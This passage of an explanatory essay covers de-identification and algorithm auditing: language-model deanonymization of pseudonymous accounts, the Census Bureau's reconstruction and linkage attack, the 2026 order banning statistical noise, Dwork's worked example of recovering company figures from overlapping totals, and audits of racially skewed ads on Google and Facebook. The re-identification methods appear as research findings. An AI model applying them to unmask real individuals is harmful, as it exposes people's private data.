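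Sweeney's work supplied part of the motive for differential privacy but almost none of its mathematics. Dinur and Nissim shared that motive. They began their paper with a hospital database and pointed out that a few ordinary attributes could identify a patient even after names were removed, but they went on to study a different attack. A textbook from 2014 is also better evidence of what persuades students than of what its authors had in mind a decade earlier. k-anonymity also influenced later research through its failures, which gave researchers a precise list of what a better definition had to withstand.

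### Language models and free text

Both k-anonymity and Safe Harbor's list of identifiers work best on data arranged in columns. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested whether language models could re-identify people from ordinary writing. The models used people's posts to match pseudonymous accounts to the right person or to another account of the same person. In the best result, they found 68 percent of the true matches, and about 90 percent of the matches they proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none of the true matches.

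Some of the people in the test had openly linked two of their own profiles, and the researchers removed the links before testing. These people may be easier to find than those who try to stay hidden. The study also used online posts, so its percentages don't apply to medical notes.

Language models weaken any protection that consists of deleting listed fields. Sweeney gave the example of a dancer who missed a month of her show, a clue that only a patient human reader would once have followed up. A language model can search thousands of documents for such clues at little cost, and no list can name them all beforehand. Differential privacy isn't a ready substitute, because it suits statistics about many people much better than the text of one person's record.

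### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau publishes tables for areas as small as a city block, and by law it must not reveal any individual's answers. For the 2010 census, it protected the tables mainly by swapping some households' records between places. In a later court declaration, John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, described how staff tested this protection by attacking the tables.

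They first used the published totals to reconstruct a record of block, age, sex, race and ethnicity for every resident, the kind of attack Dinur and Nissim had studied. About 46 percent of the reconstructed records exactly matched a real one. They then linked the records to commercial data that included names, as Sweeney had done with the voter list. They checked the results against the confidential answers and confirmed 52 million re-identifications, or 17 percent of the population.

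Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022) that the Bureau had not compared its results with random guessing. Their simulation suggested that chance would produce most of the matches between reconstructed and real records. Barth-Jones had made a similar objection about the re-identification of Weld.

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. Officials said that faster computers and wider access to voter lists and commercial data had made re-identification easier, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). Sweeney makes the same argument, though that doesn't show that her work caused the decision. The Bureau left state population totals exact. It added noise to more detailed tables at each level from the nation down to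 the block, then adjusted the results so that they added up and contained no negative counts.

For the redistricting file, which states use to draw voting districts, the Bureau set a total ε of 19.61, which gave each resident only a very loose formal guarantee. In the formula above, that value allows a ratio of about 330 million. This is the worst case across every table in the file, and any single table used only a small part of the total. The Bureau chose the figure partly because users had complained that earlier test data were too inaccurate.

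Alabama sued to block the method and later dropped the case. A 2025 suit in Florida challenged both differential privacy and how the Bureau filled in missing data for residents of group housing. A court dismissed it on 3 February 2026 because the plaintiffs had sued too late, according to Loyola Law School. The plaintiffs refiled, but Michigan Public reports that the case now concerns a different technique.

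### The order of 4 June 2026

Four months after that dismissal, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned noise altogether. Its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), also known as DAO 216-26, covers all statistical products that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. It makes "coarsening" (rounding, grouping or using ranges) the preferred method. The agencies may suppress values only as a last resort, when the law rules out coarsening or when coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness.

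K-anonymity relies on two operations, coarsening and suppression. But the order doesn't require k-anonymity, since it sets no minimum group size or other test that a finished table must pass. It leaves existing confidentiality law in place and directs the agencies to evaluate the law that applies to each product.

The ban extends well beyond differential privacy. The order doesn't name individual techniques, but Bureau leaders told data users they would interpret it as banning swapping, according to The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026). The Bureau had used swapping since the 1990 census.

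#### The case for the order

The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) defends the order as making accurate information the first priority, after added noise had raised concerns that the statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. A Commerce spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's products, but did not respond when asked for examples.

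The complaint about accuracy has some merit. Adding noise deliberately makes a block's count inaccurate, and residents can sometimes tell. Coarsening can keep a figure exact, but the figure then describes a larger area or a broader group. The Bureau concedes that its new methods can reduce the detail it publishes, especially for small areas and small populations.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) offers the best practical support for the order. BEA was about to start adding noise to its statistics but switched to rounding and aggregation, which it says allows it to publish more data while protecting companies' answers. However, its statistics describe businesses, so its experience may not transfer to block-level data about people.

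#### The critics' reply

Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, argues that taking away tools such as noise does not change the trade-off between privacy and detail. The Association of Public Data Users, in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), predicts that the order will lead to less privacy, less usable data or both.

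Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a post that other computer scientists also signed, argues that coarsening can fail even on its own terms. Dwork imagines a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler are publicly owned. Suppose the Bureau never publishes a figure for a single company, only these totals of employees (the numbers are invented):

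| Published total | Employees |
|---|---|
| North Bend, both companies | 40 |
| South Bend, both companies | 35 |
| Both breweries | 50 |
| Both bottlers | 25 |
| Both publicly owned companies | 45 |

The totals for the breweries and the publicly owned companies add up to 95, which counts North Bend's brewery twice and each South Bend company once. Subtracting South Bend's total of 35 leaves 60, so North Bend's brewery has 30 employees. Further subtraction shows that the other three companies have 10, 20 and 15. Every published figure is coarsened but exact, and together they reveal how many employees each company has. With noise in each total, the same arithmetic would give only rough estimates.

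The Bureau could prevent this by withholding some of the totals, but to use coarsening and suppression safely, it would have to check all the tables together, and census tables overlap in far more ways than these five totals. Abowd expects a drastic loss of detail as a result. He told NPR that most political mapmakers would probably find the 2030 redistricting data unusable.

Dwork also calls the order political and says that it bypassed legally required procedures. She cites a paper in which the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by White House budget director Russell Vought, complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to learn individuals' citizenship status from the census. This objection does not appear in the order. The Census Project notes that internal orders like this one don't need a public comment period, but many data users thought an internal order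 was the wrong way to make so large a change.

#### Its status in December 2026

The order was still in force in December 2026, but its main effects had yet to appear. It first delayed the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large yearly survey of households. In a 4 September letter from The Census Project (2026), more than 100 organisations asked the Commerce Department to resolve the delay. The Bureau released the survey's one-year estimates on 29 October, about seven weeks later than usual.

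CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of the new tables with those of the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence of lost data. The comparison was a weak test because the tables were one-year estimates, which mostly cover areas with at least 65,000 residents. The Bureau is also phasing in the new methods for this survey until 2029. Until then, it may use internal files that already contain noise, as long as it adds no more.

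The five-year estimates, which cover much smaller places, will be a harder test. The Census Bureau (2026) said on 4 December that it was working to release them in January 2027. It plans to publish trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027. A new administration could revoke the order before that census, but by then the Bureau will have spent years designing and testing a count without noise.

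## From Sweeney's advertising study to algorithm auditing

In 2012, a Google search for Sweeney's name brought up an ad headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" The advertiser, a seller of public records called Instant Checkmate, had no arrest record for her. Searches for three women named Kristen brought up none of the company's ads, although its database listed arrests for two of them. Sweeney credits Adam Tanner with first suspecting a pattern. She tested this with an early algorithm audit, in which a researcher varies a system's inputs from outside and compares its outputs across groups.

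### How Sweeney tested the ads

*Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) started from 63 first names. Nearly all came from two earlier studies that had used birth records to find names given mostly to Black or mostly to white babies. Sweeney added Latanya and Latisha.

The ads appeared only for full names, so she also needed real people's surnames. She searched Google for each first name with a degree such as "PhD", then searched PeekYou, a people-search site, and collected 2,184 full names. In the photographs she could check, about 88 percent of the people with Black-identifying names appeared to be Black, and 96 percent of those with white-identifying names appeared to be white.

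In September and October 2012, she searched for every name on google.com and on reuters.com, a news site that carried ads supplied by Google. She cleared the browser's history before each search so earlier searches would not affect the ads. Several companies advertised public records, but on Reuters only Instant Checkmate used the word "arrest".

| Site | Names | Instant Checkmate ads | Ads suggesting an arrest |
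|---|---|---|---|
| reuters.com | Black-identifying | 488 | 291 (60%) |
| reuters.com | white-identifying | 638 | 308 (48%) |
| google.com | Black-identifying | 366 | 335 (92%) |
| google.com | white-identifying | 66 | 53 (80%) |

Sweeney used a chi-square test, which compares the actual counts with those expected if both groups of names got the same mix of ads. On Reuters, 599 of the 1,126 ads suggested an arrest, so about 260 of the 488 ads for Black-identifying names would be expected to suggest one, but 291 did. A gap at least that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand (χ² = 14.32). The Google result was also significant (χ² = 7.71, p < 0.01).

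The test treats every ad as independent, but ads for the same first name may resemble each other. Dustin, a white-identifying name, drew arrest ads 81 percent of the time on Reuters, while Imani, a Black-identifying name, drew them 25 percent of the time. Counting each first name once gives averages of 59 percent for Black-identifying names and 47 percent for white-identifying names. That gap is about 2.9 standard errors, so the result still holds, but the evidence for it is weaker.

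On google.com, the larger disparity was in whether an ad appeared. Instant Checkmate had 366 ads for 835 Black-identifying names and 66 for 1,349 white-identifying names. The chi-square test does not measure this difference because it compares only the wording of the ads that appeared.

Sweeney also applied a rule of thumb from US employment law. As she explained in a magazine version of the study, an investigator calculates the percentage of each group affected by a practice and divides the smaller by the larger. A ratio below 80 percent suggests discrimination. For the ads on Reuters, she compared the shares of neutral ads, 40 and 52 percent, which gave a ratio of 77 percent. Comparing the shares of arrest ads instead gives 81 percent, which passes. Regulators usually compare favourable outcomes such as hiring, which supports her choice, but the Reuters result is so close to the threshold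 that it depends on which shares are compared. The employment rule doesn't cover these ads in any case.

### What could have caused the gap

Instant Checkmate may have written more arrest ads for Black-identifying names, but the company told Sweeney that it had given Google the same ad text for groups of last names, regardless of first names.

Google's system could also have learned the pattern from its users. An advertiser could submit several ad texts for the same search. Google showed them equally often at first, then favoured whichever attracted more clicks. If people clicked on "Arrested?" slightly more often beside Black-identifying names, the system would start showing it there more often, even if nobody at either company intended this. Sweeney also wondered whether Google's method of storing ads for quick delivery played a part. Both companies denied racial profiling, according to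 Privacy International's *Embedded racism determines online advertising placement*.

Sweeney could see only the finished ads. To tell these explanations apart, she would have needed the ad texts that Instant Checkmate submitted and the number of clicks on each, which the companies held.

Sweeney took some of her names from a more tightly controlled study. In 2003 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers virtually identical résumés under different names, and white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks. Since little else differed between the résumés, the name itself must have caused the gap. Sweeney searched for the names of real people, whose surnames also differed. If Instant Checkmate did assign its ad texts by surname, that could explain part of her result.

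### Student audits and voter websites

Sweeney was the founding editor of *Technology Science*, a journal that published similar investigations, some by undergraduates. In 2015 four Harvard students, Keyon Vafa, Christian Haigh, Alvin Leung and Noah Yonack, published *Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service*. The test-preparation company's website asked for a ZIP code before quoting a price, so the students entered ZIP codes from across the country and compared the quotes with census data. The same package cost between $6,600 and $8,400 depending on location.

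The news organisation ProPublica followed up the work and found that Asians were nearly twice as likely as other people to be quoted a higher price. The company replied that its prices reflected local costs and competition. Unlike in Sweeney's study, the immediate cause was visible. The price depended on the ZIP code, and Asian families were more likely to live where prices were high.

Sweeney, Yoo and Zang published their study of voter websites in the journal. In 2016, 35 states and the District of Columbia let voters change their registration details online. The sites checked identity by asking for personal details that an impostor could find or buy, much like the quasi-identifiers in a linkage attack.

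### Facebook's audience tools

Zang's next study was also about advertising. A Facebook advertiser could upload a list of customers and ask for a Lookalike audience, a much larger group of users who resembled them. In a 2019 legal settlement, Facebook agreed to offer a different version for housing, job and credit ads. This version, Special Ad Audiences, ignored age, gender, ZIP code and several other profile details when finding similar users.

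Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested the new tool before Zang did. They acted as advertisers, so unlike Sweeney, they could control what went into the system. They built customer lists from voter records and paid for ads aimed at the resulting audiences. When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1 percent of the people who saw the ad through a Lookalike audience, and still 91.2 percent through a Special Ad audience.

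They also took the role of an employer looking for people like its current staff. For the staff list, they used Facebook's own employees, found by generating every possible fb.com address with two to five letters before the @ sign. When they aimed a job ad at the resulting Special Ad audience, 88 percent of the people it reached were men, compared with 54 percent for an audience built from random phone numbers.

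Zang extended this work in the second chapter of his thesis, which he also published as the paper *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*. He used the public list of about eight million North Carolina voters, which includes their self-reported race, and set aside a million Black and a million white voters for comparison. From the rest, he drew lists of 10,000 people of one race and uploaded each to Facebook as a customer list. Facebook then returned the 1 percent of its US users most similar to the people on that list.

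Facebook doesn't report the race of an audience, so Zang borrowed a method of subtraction from Sapiezynski and colleagues. In one test in 2021, Facebook estimated that an ad could reach 299,000 of the million Black voters in a day. When Zang excluded a Lookalike audience built from Black voters, the estimate fell to 160,000, so 139,000 of those voters were in the audience. The same steps found 17,000 white voters in it. The Black share of the overlap was therefore:

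139,000 / (139,000 + 17,000) = 89 percent

An audience that favoured neither race would have a share of about 50 percent. Zang ran the tests in January 2020 and January 2021. He also narrowed some lists to people with typically Black names who lived in mostly Black ZIP codes.

| Customer list | Tool | Share of the list's race, 2020 | Share of the list's race, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 83% | 89% |
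| Black voters, typical names and ZIP codes | Lookalike | 93% | 94% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 83% | 76% |
| Black voters, typical names and ZIP codes | Special Ad | 97% | 89% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 73% | 71% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 83% | 81% |

These percentages describe only the users who were also in Zang's voter sample. His summary for Brookings, *Solving the problem of racially discriminatory advertising on Facebook*, gives a worked example in which those users were 156,000 of the 2.3 million people in the audience. Zang also relied on Facebook's estimates of whom an ad could reach, so he measured who was eligible to see an ad, not who saw it.

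Sapiezynski and colleagues had already found a racial skew in both tools. Their Special Ad audience built from Black voters included 62 percent of the Black voters they could measure and 12 percent of the white ones. If the two groups were about equal in size, Black voters made up roughly 84 percent of those included, close to Zang's figure for 2020. Zang added a second year, included Asian and Hispanic voters, and ran the tests with typical names and ZIP codes. The bias was not universal. In 2021, Special Ad audiences built from Asian voters were 36 to 44 percent Asian, compared with an expected 33 percent.

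He also examined the ready-made groups that Facebook offered advertisers. In August 2020, after a boycott by more than 1,000 companies, Facebook withdrew a group called "African American (US)" but kept one called "African-American Culture". The withdrawn group had reached 150,000 Black voters in North Carolina and 428,000 white ones. In 2021 the remaining group reached 142,000 Black voters and 109,000 white ones, so advertisers could single out Black users more precisely with it than with the withdrawn group.

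### Why ignoring race did not remove the bias

Special Ad Audiences relied on "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a system can't discriminate by a trait it doesn't use. But other information can stand in for the missing trait. Facebook knows what its users do online and who their friends are, and both differ by race. Zang cites research in which white Americans' social networks were, on average, 91 percent white and Black Americans' were 83 percent Black. A system that looks for people who behave like those on a list of Black customers will tend to find more Black users.

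The Special Ad tool ignored ZIP codes, yet Zang found that its 2021 audiences had a Black share 12 percentage points higher when the customer list came from mostly Black ZIP codes. With lists of white voters, the Special Ad audiences were more skewed than the Lookalike audiences in both years. Friendships and online behaviour are likely explanations, but Zang did not test them because he couldn't look inside the system. The bias remained even though Facebook had left out the details it promised to, and Sapiezynski and colleagues stressed that the company had not broken the settlement.

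In August 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed a rule that would have made the same idea a legal defence. A company accused of discrimination could have argued that its model didn't use protected traits or close substitutes for them. HUD dropped that wording in September 2020 after public criticism. Sapiezynski and colleagues' findings and Zang's later paper support the critics' argument, but both came out after the public had submitted its comments.

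### Journalism, lawsuits and the current rules

Reporters and plaintiffs brought about the first changes to Facebook's tools. In October 2016, ProPublica showed that an advertiser could exclude users by "ethnic affinity" from a housing ad. Plaintiffs cited its report in a class action filed the next month. A year later, ProPublica bought more discriminatory housing ads, and Facebook approved each one within three minutes. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in 2018 after its own investigation, and Washington State's attorney general won an agreement that same year after a 20-month investigation. The 2019 settlement that created Special Ad Audiences ended the Alliance's case and several others, months before Sapiezynski and colleagues published their audit.

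HUD brought its own charge against Facebook days after that settlement, and the case passed to the Justice Department. In June 2022 the department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, and announced a settlement the same day. Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to change how it delivered those ads. The agreement was due to run until June 2026.

The academic audits may have contributed to this second settlement. They had shown that the tool created under the first settlement didn't work as a safeguard, and Facebook's own civil rights audit had acknowledged the 2019 research. There is less reason to credit Zang's paper specifically, which appeared later and confirmed a problem that was already public.

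The new settlement also covered delivery, the stage at which Facebook chooses who in an eligible audience will see an ad. Sapiezynski and colleagues had aimed several job ads at the same, roughly balanced audience. Women made up 72 percent of the people shown an ad for supermarket jobs, while men made up 66 percent of those shown one for artificial intelligence jobs. Meta responded with the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who have seen a housing ad with the eligible audience and adjusts delivery to narrow the difference. Sweeney had suggested in 2013 that Google build a similar check into its ads, but the resemblance doesn't show that Meta got the idea from her.

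*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the system with real ads. The system reduced the differences between groups but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement allowed this drop in reach because a platform could meet its targets by showing an opportunity to fewer people in the favoured group instead of more people in the other.

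The researchers found two other weaknesses in the terms. The settlement counted how many times an ad appeared, so showing it repeatedly to one person could count the same as reaching several people. It also let Meta apply the system only to small advertisers. The researchers then tested their own method, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so the extra expense was avoidable.

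### Did the 2013 study launch algorithmic fairness?

The *Long Bio* on Sweeney's website says that her advertising study "ignited the new research area known as algorithmic fairness". Her Shorenstein Center profile also credits her with launching the field.

The dates don't support the broad version of this claim. Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and colleagues posted *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) 21 months before Sweeney's study, and the standard citation is to the 2012 conference version. They proposed that a system should treat similar people similarly. If M(x) is the set of probabilities with which the system gives person x each possible outcome, then for any two people x and y:

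D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d measures how different the two people are for the task, and D measures how differently the system treats them. For instance, two people with almost the same ability to repay a loan should have almost the same chance of seeing an ad for a good credit card. The hard part is choosing d, since a biased measure of similarity would produce biased results.

Dwork and her colleagues linked the definition to differential privacy and used online advertising as their main example. They had already argued that hiding race from a system would not make it fair. Sweeney mentions their work in her paper as research under way.

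Her method also had older roots. For decades, fair housing investigators had sent out pairs of people with similar finances but different races to ask about the same home. Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment used the same approach to study hiring, and Sweeney applied it to a commercial advertising system.

Her influence on later audits is easier to document. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015), Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta discussed her study as earlier work and presented software that could find such differences automatically. They created simulated users who differed only in their stated gender, and found that Google showed the simulated men many more ads for a service that coached people for highly paid jobs. Zang calls Sweeney's study an early, high-profile example of a digital audit, though he is her collaborator and therefore not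 an independent source. University teachers also use the study. For example, the slides from Data, Responsibly present students with her possible explanations for the results.

At least one later audit did not follow from Sweeney's study. Sapiezynski and colleagues reviewed earlier audits of search engines, hiring sites and face recognition without naming her study. They thanked two ProPublica reporters, Ava Kofman and Ariana Tobin, for suggesting the experiments they ran with job and credit ads.
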